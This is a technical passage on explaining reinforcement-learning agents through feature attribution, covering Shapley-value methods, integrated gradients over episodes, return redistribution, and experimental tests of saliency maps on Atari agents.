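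Suppose there are two such cars. Agent A follows the arrow and turns at random if it can't see one. Agent B turns right if it sees either a right arrow or "10 miles", and turns at random if it sees neither. These are their probabilities of turning right:

| Agent | Both features | Direction only | Distance only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For each car, the attributions to direction and distance sum to 0.5. For Agent A, learning the direction adds 0.5 whether or not the distance is already known, so direction gets 0.5 and distance gets 0. For Agent B, whichever feature is learned first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

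The cars behave identically whenever they can see the whole sign. They differ only in the third column, which describes a situation that may never occur on the road. An analyst who assumes either answer for that case therefore decides the attribution in advance.

SVERL's averaging always gives Agent B's answer here. The car passes two junctions on its route, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. You can tell from the distance alone which junction the car has reached and which way it turns, so distance gets an attribution of 0.25 even if the car's program never reads it.

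Marginal averaging, which mixes values from different states, would assign distance an attribution of 0 in that case, and would also correctly assign 0 to direction for a program that read only the distance. To do so, it has to give the program a sign that points left and shows 10 miles, which doesn't exist on this route. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret, and because trained networks rarely ignore an input completely. Both points are reasonable, but marginal averaging is still the better choice for finding out which part of the sign the program reads, since SVERL can't distinguish the two programs.

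### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL explains three targets and treats each as a separate game in which the features are the players. Each game needs its own definition of what happens when only some features are known.

| Target | What the features divide | Value when only some features are known |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Probability of an action | Average probability over matching states |
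| Outcome | Expected return | Return if the agent acts on those average probabilities in this state and normally in all others |
| Prediction | An estimate of the expected return | Average estimate over matching states |

Beechey and colleagues restate the four Shapley axioms for each game. For behaviour, they become:

- **Efficiency** (completeness): the scores sum to the action's probability in this state minus its average probability over all visited states.
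- **Nullity** (the dummy axiom): a feature scores 0 if learning it never changes the average probability, whatever else is known.
- **Symmetry:** two features get equal scores if learning either one always has the same effect.
- **Linearity:** if a policy follows one of two others at random at each step, its scores are the weighted average of theirs.

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all four axioms in each game. But the axioms apply to the averaged probabilities rather than to the policy itself, so a distance reading that the program ignores can still receive nonzero attribution despite the nullity axiom.

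Linearity also fails as the paper words it, because mixing policies changes how often each state is visited. Suppose one car turns right at its first junction and left at its second, while another turns left at the first and arrives immediately. At the first junction, the total to divide for turning right is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ for the first car and 0 for the second, an average of $\tfrac14$. A car that picks between the two policies at random at each junction reaches the second junction on only half its trips. It turns right at a third of the junctions it meets, so its total at the first junction is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$, not $\tfrac14$. The axiom holds for a weighted sum of the two games, but that sum isn't the mixed policy's game.

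In the road-sign example, every turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. From the first junction both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the return is 8 either way. At the second junction, turning left earns 9 and turning right takes the car off the map for a return of −1. SVERL gives direction and distance equal scores throughout:

| Target | Each feature at the first junction | Each feature at the second junction |
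|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its return. At the second, a car that couldn't see the sign would turn at random and earn 4 on average, so seeing the sign adds 5 to its average return. The predicted returns, 8 and 9, are each compared with their average of 8.5. Seeing the first sign lowers the estimate because it shows that the car has further to go.

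True information can have a negative outcome score. In a small grid world from the same paper, an agent in one cell should always move north. If it knows neither coordinate, it moves north six times in seven. If it knows only its $y$-coordinate, it moves north just two thirds of the time, because it might be in a neighbouring cell where the right move is east. The $y$-coordinate scores −1/6, and the $x$-coordinate, which is enough to determine the right move, scores 1/3.

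An outcome score is calculated as if the agent lacked a feature only in the state being explained and saw everything in all other states. It therefore measures the value of an observation at one moment. Dividing the return among the steps of an episode is a separate problem.

Signed scores can't be averaged into a general ranking of features. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's behaviour and prediction scores average 0 over the states the agent visits, because the scores measure departures from an average over those same states. Outcome scores need not average 0, but the researchers are unsure what a nonzero average would mean.

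### A forecast is not an achievement

Attributing a value estimate shows which features would help an observer forecast the agent's return. The agent still acts on everything it sees, so these scores can't show what it would lose if it couldn't see a feature.

Beechey and colleagues demonstrate this with tic-tac-toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is 0 in every position it meets. In their example, the opponent holds two squares of a line, and the agent must block the third or lose. The prediction scores are all 0 because no square helps predict a result that never varies. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two squares, since an agent that couldn't see them would sometimes fail to block.

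Several studies of power grids and traffic signals from 2020 and 2021 explained their agents by running SHAP on the value function. Beechey and colleagues show that this is the prediction game with marginal averaging. Anyone who read such scores as an account of the agent's behaviour would conclude from the tic-tac-toe position that the opponent's threat didn't matter. This toy example shows that the reading can fail, but not that the earlier studies reached wrong conclusions about their own agents.

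A clue's prediction score can have the opposite sign to its behaviour and outcome scores. In a version of Mastermind with two-letter codes made of As and Bs, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, which leaves two possible codes. The clue gets large positive behaviour and outcome scores because it guides the next guess. Its prediction score is negative because a clue of 0 would have left only one code and a better expected result.

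The forecast sometimes matches behaviour. In a dice game from the same paper, a die lowers the value estimate exactly when the best policy would roll it again. An analyst can't assume they match without checking, and checking requires computing the behaviour scores anyway.

### Approximating the scores

An exact SVERL score requires an average over states for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features. Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, was near the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could compute.

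Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace most of this work with trained networks. Their method, FastSVERL, explains behaviour in three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with some features hidden. States that look the same after hiding require the same answer, so the network learns their average.
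2. Train a second network to output the Shapley values directly, using the least-squares view of the Shapley value described earlier.
3. Add the same amount to every feature's score so that the scores sum to the required total.

A placeholder for hidden features is valid here because the first network receives it as input throughout training. Because of the third step, checking the sum of the attributions does not test their accuracy. Predictions can be attributed in the same way, but attributing outcomes requires another network that estimates the return for each combination of state and hidden features.

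The researchers compared these scores with exact ones in a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all the networks used to compute the outcome scores. That bound allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would be large compared with behaviour scores like the 0.25 in the road-sign example. Errors were also low for behaviour and predictions in a game with 15 features and over 100,000 states.

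In larger games, training for behaviour scores took about the same number of updates whatever the size:

| Features | Possible states | Updates for the averages | Updates for the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | At least 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | At least 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | At least 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

These figures measure when training settled down and don't show when the scores became accurate. In a separate test on grid worlds, the number of updates the networks needed to reach a fixed error grew with the number of states but barely changed with the number of features. The outcome network's final training error was nearly five times as high in the largest Mastermind game as in the smallest, although part of the difference may be due to larger rewards.

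A variant that takes less computation skips the first network and uses the policy's output at one randomly chosen matching state. In the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the training time for behaviour scores and made them more accurate, because errors in the first network no longer reached the second. It saved little time for outcome scores. The variant also needs matching states among those the agent has stored, and in a large game the only match may be the state itself. Sparse data cause the same problem for conditional averages elsewhere.

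Beechey and Şimşek say they can't verify accuracy in the large games, where exact scores are infeasible to compute. They show one example from the 36-feature game in which the recent guesses get the credit and the unused rows get almost none, as a sensible player would expect. Such plausibility is weak evidence of accuracy. In a 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi game and published an interpretation of the swapped values, which they later corrected.

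They also acknowledge several technical limits. Scores are less accurate when the networks learn from data that earlier versions of the agent collected, even after reweighting. There is no proof that the outcome network converges. In continuous state spaces, stored experience covers only a small part of the states the agent could encounter. The researchers ran no user studies and didn't record computing time, so the paper reports the amount of computation only in training updates.

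## Attributing outcomes across many time steps

An agent's network only maps observations to actions. Each action then changes the environment, which determines what the agent observes next. An early observation can therefore determine how an episode ends without being an input to any later decision. Gradients of the network don't capture this effect because part of it passes through the environment.

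### A key and a door

Suppose an agent in a corridor sees a key at step 1 and picks it up. At step 10 it reaches a locked door, opens it and earns a reward of 1. The policy reads only the current observation. At the door, the observation consists of $c$, which is 1 if the agent is carrying the key, and $f$, which is 1 if it is facing the door. The agent tries to open the door with probability $c \times f$.

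With a baseline of zeros, IG gives each of these features half the credit for the action. The observation of the key at step 1 gets no score because it isn't an input at step 10. Yet an agent that had missed the key would have arrived with $c = 0$ and received no reward. Giving the policy a memory doesn't necessarily help. An analyst could trace its hidden state back to step 1, but if the policy relies on $c$ at the door, the observation of the key would still score about 0.

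Crediting the earlier event requires a function that covers the whole episode. Let $k$ be 1 if the agent picks up the key and $d$ be 1 if it tries the door. The return is then

$$G = k \times d$$

From a baseline of zeros, IG and the Shapley value both give each event 1/2, by their usual rules for products. (The outcome scores of Beechey and colleagues also divide an expected return, but only among the features of a single state.)

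The formula for $G$ is known here only because the corridor is an invented example. For a real task, someone has to learn $G$ from recorded episodes or estimate it by running the agent.

### Redistributing the return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, learned such a function to train agents faster. Common methods for learning Q-values pass a delayed reward back about one step per episode. An action ten steps before the end gets its first update in the tenth episode at the earliest. With a learning rate of 0.1, that update is $10^{-11}$ times the reward.

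RUDDER shortens the delay in three steps:

1. Train a recurrent network to predict an episode's return from its states and actions.
2. Divide the prediction among the time steps with an attribution method.
3. Rescale the shares so that they sum to the actual return, and give them to the agent as rewards at those steps.

The researchers proved that the new rewards leave the best policies unchanged.

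If the network can predict the return from the last state alone, for example because the final observation shows an open door, an accurate attribution would give the last step all the credit. To prevent this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between successive states. For Atari games, it adds the current frame so that the input includes objects that don't move, but this may again let the network predict some of the return from the last state.

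The attribution method changed between versions of the paper. In 2018, the researchers used IG for two Atari games and LRP for a small artificial task. In the final version, from 2019, all the experiments use differences between successive predictions. If $F$ is the network's prediction from the part of the episode seen so far, step $t$ gets

$$h_t = F(x_1, \dots, x_t) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

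These differences, plus the prediction before the first step, sum to the prediction for the full episode.

The reason for the change is that IG's score for an early step depends on later steps. Suppose agents in the corridor pick up the key half the time and, independently, try the door half the time. A perfect predictor's output starts at 1/4, rises to 1/2 if the agent takes the key, and ends at 1 or 0.

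| Episode | Method | Start | Taking the key | At the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, tries the door | IG | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | Successive predictions | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Takes the key, ignores the door | IG | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Successive predictions | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |

IG credits taking the key with 1/2 or 0, depending on what happens later. For a learning agent this amounts to a random reward, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the variance can be even larger than in the original task. Using the difference between successive predictions instead credits the key with 1/4 whatever happens later.

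That is decisive for training, but not for explaining a finished episode, where hindsight is no disadvantage. Using successive predictions also violates symmetry. In the first episode, the key and the door play the same role and are equally common, but they get 1/4 and 1/2 because the method adds events only in the order they happened. The Shapley value averages over all orders and would give each 3/8. An event's score also depends on how predictable it was. If every agent tried the door, trying it would score 0, even though the agent would earn nothing without trying it.

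RUDDER's 2018 Atari results came from its IG variant. In Bowling, the reward arrives more than 200 frames after the first relevant action. RUDDER scored 108.6 after 12 million frames, while the best other agent scored 77.3 after 200 million. In Venture, it scored 1,147, behind only an agent that had trained on 22.8 billion frames and scored 1,813. The researchers chose these games because they suited the method, and RUDDER also included a new exploration strategy and a memory of surprising episodes. The scores show that the full system learns quickly, but not that IG credited the right frames.

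### Dividing a team's Q-value

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, objected to RUDDER's straight-line path from an all-zero baseline because features don't change that way during an episode. They used the episode itself as the integration path.

Their problem was a team of agents that share one reward, where each member needs its own signal to learn from. A central network estimates the team's Q-value, $Q_{\text{tot}}$, from all the members' observations and actions, written $x_t$ at step $t$. The baseline is the final state $x_T$, where no reward remains and the Q-value is 0. From there the path runs back through the recorded episode to $x_t$, with a straight line between each pair of neighbouring steps. If $X_i$ is the set of features belonging to member $i$, that member's share is

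$$Q^i = \sum_{j \in X_i} \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \mathrm{IG}_j(x_k, x_{k+1})$$

By completeness on each segment, the shares sum to $Q_{\text{tot}}(x_t)$.

The method integrates along a path through time but divides credit among agents. Grouping the same scores by time step would not solve the key-and-door problem. Each segment's scores sum to $Q_{\text{tot}}(x_k) - Q_{\text{tot}}(x_{k+1})$, which on average equals the reward at that step if the Q-value is accurate and undiscounted. An agent that reliably opens the door has a Q-value of 1 along the corridor and 0 afterwards, so opening the door would get all the credit.

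Using a recorded episode as the path keeps the intermediate points closer to real states than a straight line from an all-zeros baseline would. But the path isn't monotone, so a feature that rises and then returns to its old value can receive credit, as in the detour that gave −1 to a feature with the same start and end values. A feature that stays constant throughout the episode receives no credit, so a unit that stayed in place for a whole battle would get none for its position.

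Yang and colleagues trained teams for battles in the game StarCraft II, with 12 runs on each of six maps. On a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, their method had a median win rate of 85%, while the best of four other methods reached 16%. When the enemy had one more Zealot, their method's win rate was 8% and the others' was 0%. On the three easiest maps, QMIX, one of the other methods, did slightly better, winning 100% of battles to their method's 94% or 95%.

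The teams also had a new kind of central network, so attribution may not explain the whole advantage. A more direct test varied the number of integration steps per segment. Training was unstable with too few steps, but five worked about as well as 25. This suggests that the accuracy of the scores affected learning, but it doesn't show that the recorded path was better than a straight one.

### The right time but the wrong feature

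RUDDER requires an attribution method that works on long sequences. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten attribution methods, including IG, on 70 artificial datasets, each with 50 features over 50 time steps. They added a constant to a known block of values in one class and subtracted it in the other, so that only this block distinguished the classes. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, reported results for those with over 95% accuracy, and compared the attribution methods with random scores.

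The methods were better at finding the important time steps than the important features. If one feature at a time step scored highly, so did almost all the others at that step. The features were independent of one another, so suppressor variables can't explain the extra high scores, although the networks may have learned to use some irrelevant features. The type of network mattered more than the attribution method. With an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network RUDDER uses, replacing the top-ranked values did not clearly lower accuracy more than replacing values at random. The replacements were drawn from the distribution that generated the data, which avoids the usual objection that the altered inputs are unnatural.

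If these results carry over to agents, an analyst might learn that step 12 mattered but not what the agent saw there. Ismail and colleagues propose a remedy that works with any attribution method:

1. Mask each time step in turn and add up how much all the scores change.
2. At the steps where the change is large, mask each feature in turn and do the same.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the final score.

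This made the maps much more accurate, but it requires a new attribution for every masked step and feature, and the products no longer sum to the change in output.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that part of IG's poor reputation on time series comes from the tests. Removing many points at once lets positive and negative effects cancel. For $10(x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), setting both features to 0 leaves the output at 0, so two important features appear irrelevant. They therefore remove points one at a time, in order of absolute score, and add up the changes:

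$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked points and $F$ gives the class probabilities. On the example, this approach counts two changes of 10. The choice of test changed the ranking of methods for a network that predicts deaths in intensive care:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% of points (lower is better) | CPD for 50 points (higher is better) |
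|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| IG, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| IG, ranked by absolute score | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP, two methods designed for time series, recovered far more of the known relevant points in an artificial dataset than IG or TIMING did, but their CPD was lower. Jang and colleagues correctly reply that a model need not use the points that generated the labels. But CPD has the older problem that removing points creates unnatural series, so we can't determine from either test which method is best.

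TIMING is a variant of IG. IG's straight path from a zero baseline scales the whole series by the same factor, so its scores never reflect what happens when only part of the pattern is present. TIMING instead keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values while the rest rises from zero, then averages over many choices of segments. For key × door, suppose that when one event is scored, the other stays at its real value half the time. The score is 1 in those cases and 1/2 when both events rise together, so each event averages 3/4. The two scores sum to 1.5 rather than 1, so TIMING does not satisfy completeness, as the paper acknowledges.

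Its advantage over IG in CPD depends partly on what replaces the removed points. In the intensive-care test, it scored 0.366 against IG's 0.342 when zeros replaced them, but only 0.177 against 0.172 when averages did. On a boiler dataset, the gain was large with either replacement.

Sequential integrated gradients, a variant for text, moves one word at a time from its baseline to its real value while the other words keep their real values. By completeness, the scores for that word's coordinates sum to the drop in output when the baseline replaces the word. Each word's total is therefore the same as its occlusion score, which can be computed without gradients.

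### Attributing the expected reward

The return can also be attributed without a learned model of it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Outcome to Representation* to find which internal parts of a language model matter for solving maths problems. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), attributes $J$, the expected reward over the responses the model might write. A correct answer might receive a reward of 1.

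The model samples its words at random and a checker marks the result, and neither step has a useful gradient. IPG uses an identity that reinforcement learning relies on to train policies:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; h)}{\partial h_i}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for one response, $a_t$ is its $t$-th token, $s_t$ is the text before that token, and $h$ is the set of internal activations. In the simplest case, the model gives one answer, which has probability $p$ of being right and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each right answer contributes $\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_i}$, and right answers occur with probability $p$, so the average contribution is $\partial p/\partial h_i$, the gradient of the expected reward.

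The identity also works when the environment can't be differentiated. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Changing the policy doesn't change how the environment responds to a given action, so the environment's part drops out of the derivative.

IPG uses this gradient in the IG formula and integrates along a straight line from zero activations to the actual ones. In theory, the scores sum to the model's normal expected reward minus its expected reward with those activations set to zero.

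The same approach would credit the sight of the key if someone could rerun the agent. Suppose the agent picks up the key with probability $x$, which measures how clearly it sees the key, and tries the door with probability $y$, which measures how clearly it sees the door. Its expected return is $xy$, so IG gives each sight a credit of 1/2 from a baseline where the agent sees neither. One could estimate this credit without modeling the corridor by running the agent with both sights dimmed to a fraction $\alpha$. The agent then succeeds with probability $\alpha^2$, and each success contributes $1/\alpha$ to the slope in $x$. The expected slope is therefore $\alpha$, which averages 1/2 over the path.

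The methods for outcomes differ in what they divide and who gets the credit:

| Method | Path | Scores sum to | Credit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER with IG (2018) | Straight line from an all-zero sequence | Predicted return, rescaled to the actual return | Time steps |
| RUDDER with successive predictions (2019) | The episode, revealed one step at a time | Predicted return, before any final correction | Time steps |
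| Q-value Path Decomposition | The recorded episode, from its end back to the current step | The team's current Q-value | Agents |
| IPG | Straight line from zero activations | Expected reward minus expected reward at the baseline | Neurons or internal features |

(For RUDDER with IG, the researchers spread the output for the all-zero sequence evenly over the steps, so the shares cover the whole prediction.)

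In practice, IPG's sum is only approximate. Li and colleagues used ten points on the path and groups of three or five responses. If a model is right 10% of the time, every response fails in 59% of groups of five, so the estimates are noisy. They also rescaled rewards within each group, so the total is no longer in units of reward. Finally, they sampled only from the more probable tokens, a case the identity doesn't cover.

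The scores still identified parts of the model that matter. In a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, setting the top-ranked internal features to zero cut accuracy on 500 competition problems from 63.0% to 28.8%, while a score for general conversation fell only from 12.1 to 10.8. Zeroing random features cut accuracy on the competition problems only to 59.8%. Amplifying the top-ranked neurons raised accuracy on school maths problems from 82.4% to 84.6%. Ranking neurons by the gradient at the actual activations, without integrating along a path, gave smaller improvements.

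The researchers also switched off random groups of neurons while the model was writing and noted which groups' removal lowered accuracy most. The overlap between those neurons and each method's top 5% was 31% for IPG, 9% for ordinary IG and 6% for random choice. On a second model, whose responses averaged about 4,000 tokens, the overlap was 25% for IPG and 7% for IG. IPG and the switching-off test both measure correctness over a whole response, while the paper describes ordinary IG as a method for single steps. The gap may therefore reflect the choice of output to attribute more than the attribution method.

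### When the output becomes input

When a language model writes a solution step by step, each token it generates has a separate attribution over all the tokens before it. For a 100-token question and a 500-token response, the last token has 599 inputs, and the whole response has 174,750 attribution scores.

Suppose a question describes 3 boxes of 4 apples each and asks for half the total number of apples. The model writes "12 apples" and then "6". If it gets the 6 by halving the written 12, changing the 3 in the question to a 5 doesn't affect the answer as long as the 12 stays in the text. The 3 therefore gets a score of about 0 for the final answer, even though it determined the 12. The written 12 corresponds to the key that the agent carries to the door.

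The chain rule does not justify multiplying attributions back through the steps, because choosing a token is a discrete jump from one word to another. For example, if the 12 gets 90% of the credit for the 6, and the 3 gets half the credit for the 12, multiplication would assign 45% of the credit for the 6 to the 3. None of the axioms covers that result.

Another option is to keep the written response fixed and attribute its total log-probability to the question:

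$$\log P(\text{response} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

This is an ordinary function of the question's word vectors, so all of IG's axioms apply. By linearity, a word's score for the response is the sum of its scores for the response's individual tokens. The 3 therefore gets credit for its effect on the 12. But the scores explain why the model wrote these exact words, not why it reached this answer. A hint in the question might change the wording of the whole solution, and therefore get a high score, even if the model would have reached the same answer without it.

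IPG accounts for other ways of reaching the answer because it attributes the expected reward. But its scores don't show which line of a solution mattered, because they add up a neuron's effect over all the tokens. Splitting the sum by token wouldn't fix this. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a response gets the same weight, so a mistaken line in a successful solution counts as favourably as the line that corrected it.

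When an agent uses tools, some of the text, such as search results, comes from the environment. The probabilities of those tokens drop out of the policy gradient, but the model's choice of search query can still get credit for what the search found.

### Which guarantees survive

The return of a single episode generally jumps as the observations change, so IG fails on it just as it fails on a choice of action. Suppose the agent always tries the door, and picks up the key when it sees the key with a clarity above 0.5. IG gives the sight of the key a score of 0 even though the return rises from 0 to 1, so completeness fails. The Shapley value can handle the jump, but computing it requires rerunning the episode with different observations.

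Random actions smooth out such jumps. If a policy's action probabilities vary smoothly with its inputs, so does the expected return over episodes of limited length, however abrupt the environment is. Exact IG scores for the expected return therefore satisfy completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They are also linear in the reward, so the scores for a speed reward and a safety reward add up to the scores for a reward that sums the two. Scores estimated from unbiased samples satisfy completeness only on average. The jumps reappear if the policy always chooses the most probable action.

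Implementation invariance still holds for scores on observations, because two policies with the same action probabilities for every input have the same expected return in the same environment. It can't hold for IPG's scores, which are assigned to neurons, because two networks that compute the same function may have different numbers of neurons.

When IG is applied to a learned model of the return, as in RUDDER and Q-value Path Decomposition, it keeps all its guarantees, but they apply to the model, not the environment. Suppose a blue wall always appears next to the key, and the model has learned to predict the return from the wall. IG then gives the credit to the wall, although painting it another colour wouldn't stop the agent from opening the door.

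## Experimental tests of attributions for agents

If the wall were painted and the agent still opened the door, that would show directly that the wall's score was misleading. Most published tests of attributions are less direct, and each type leaves different questions unanswered.

| Test | Procedure | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomization | Replace the trained weights with random ones and recompute the scores | The scores depend little on what the network learned | Whether the scores are right |
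| Deletion or insertion | Remove or restore inputs in order of score and record the output | The ranking is poor for this way of removing inputs | How the model treats realistic inputs |
| Planted cause | Build a task in which the relevant feature is known | The method misses a known cause, if the model uses it | Whether the method works on natural tasks |
| Change to the game | Alter an object in the simulator and run the agent | A specific claim about behaviour is false | Which internal computation produces the behaviour |

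### Random weights and deleted pixels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map shows attribution scores as a heat map over an image. The researchers randomized the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and found that the maps from guided backpropagation barely changed. These maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network.

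IG's maps also kept visible traces of the image, partly because pixels that match the baseline always score 0. With a black baseline, the map of a white digit on a black background therefore shows the digit even for a random network, though the scores within the digit can change completely. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the 2018 conclusions may reflect the chosen tasks rather than the methods. The test can only reject methods, because even a random-number generator seeded with the weights would pass.

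The usual deletion test gives the network images unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) avoids this by removing the top-ranked pixels and training a new network on the modified images. IG's ranking did no better than a random one. But the new network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored, so this result doesn't show that IG's attributions were wrong for the original. Rong et al. (2022) also found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, which distorts the comparison.

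*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) ran both kinds of test on agents that played four Atari games. It compared five methods that alter parts of the screen and record the change in the Q-values, but did not include IG.

The method of Greydanus and colleagues, which blurs part of the screen, did poorly on the randomization test because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. Blacking out the region instead of blurring it made no real difference, but scoring only the chosen action's Q-value fixed the problem. The original method sums the squared changes in all the Q-values. A random output layer still passes on changes from the layer below, so that sum can stay similar even when the Q-values have become meaningless.

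For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues started from a screen filled with black or random values and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, in order of score. They recorded two outputs: the chosen action's Q-value, as a measure of how good the state is, and its advantage, which is that Q-value minus the average over all actions. A higher score means that the output rose faster. These are the averages over 1,000 Pac-Man states:

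| Method | Q-value, black fill | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, black fill | Advantage, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black does far better than a random map if the test also uses black, but worse than a random map if the test uses random values. Occlusion with grey, the average of the random fill, shows the opposite pattern. The test therefore largely measures whether the method and the test replace missing pixels in the same way, as did the earlier tests of image baselines. When the fills match, occlusion does better for the Q-value and SARFA does better for the advantage.

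### Rebuilding the agent's choice from its scores

IG itself was among the methods that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested on agents. They asked whether attributions contain enough information to predict the agent's next action. For Pac-Man, the procedure was:

1. Attribute the score of each possible action to every food pellet.
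2. Assign each pellet the action for which its score is highest.
3. Let the pellets vote, with less weight for those further from the agent.
4. Count how often the winning action is the one the agent prefers.

The weights fall quickly with distance, from 0.37 for a pellet one step away to 0.02 for a pellet two steps away. In the other games, the votes came from enemy ships or bricks instead of pellets. IG used a baseline of zeros and 50 integration steps.

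| Method | Pac-Man, grid input | Pac-Man, screen input | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| SARFA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Gradient | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| IG | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The grid version has four moves, so random guessing would agree with the agent 25% of the time, and IG's 29% is barely better. A second voting rule counted all pellets within a fixed distance equally and used whichever distance gave the best agreement. Under this rule, IG's agreement was 30%, 32%, 27% and 38%, while occlusion's was 66%, 40%, 34% and 46%.

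This is the most direct evidence here against using IG with a zero baseline to predict an agent's moves. IG probably does poorly because its path passes through boards that can't occur in play. In the grid version, the zero baseline is a board without Pac-Man, and the points between it and the real board contain fractions of objects, like the half-bishop in chess. Occlusion removes one pellet at a time, which leaves a board that can occur in play. Chen and colleagues also suspected the baseline and the meaningless intermediate states, but they didn't try another baseline.

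The test also depends on the voting rule, which ignores the size of the scores once each pellet is assigned an action. An attribution could therefore describe the Q-values correctly and still do badly in the vote.

### Moving the objects in the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, began by surveying how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents. They found 46 claims in 11 of 90 papers. Forty of the claims gave a reason for the agent's behaviour, for example that a racing agent recognized dawn from the colours of the sky and prepared for the next race. Only 3 of the 46 had further experimental support.

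Some claims were too vague to test. One was that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not made this mistake. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for claims, stating which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results from it.

They then tested three claims in versions of Atari games that let a researcher set the state directly. Changing the state makes the game draw a proper new screen, whereas editing pixels can produce one that no game state would generate. For each claim, they computed three kinds of map, none of which used IG: Jacobian maps, which use plain gradients; perturbation maps, which blur small regions; and object maps, which mask whole objects.

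In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the upper bricks, and a well-known explanation of trained agents' play is that they learn to aim for tunnels. In one frame, a saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues then mirrored the bricks. If the agent recognized tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened to the left and strengthened to the right.

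The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence. This refutes the inference from the map that the agent had a general concept of tunnels. The map may still have been right about the network, because the agent may have learned to use tunnels only in some places. Distinguishing this from a faulty map would require measuring whether the agent still sends the ball towards the moved tunnel. Huber and colleagues similarly object that such a study can't show whether a map is faulty or a good map was misread.

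**The score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. One explanation was that the agent used the score to follow a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran the agent 50 times for up to 1,000 steps. The rewards fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the highlight:

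| Displayed score | Object map | Perturbation map | Jacobian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| New random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

(The text of *Exploratory Not Explanatory* calls the object-map correlations insignificant for all but one intervention, but its table shows three of the four as significant. All are weak.)

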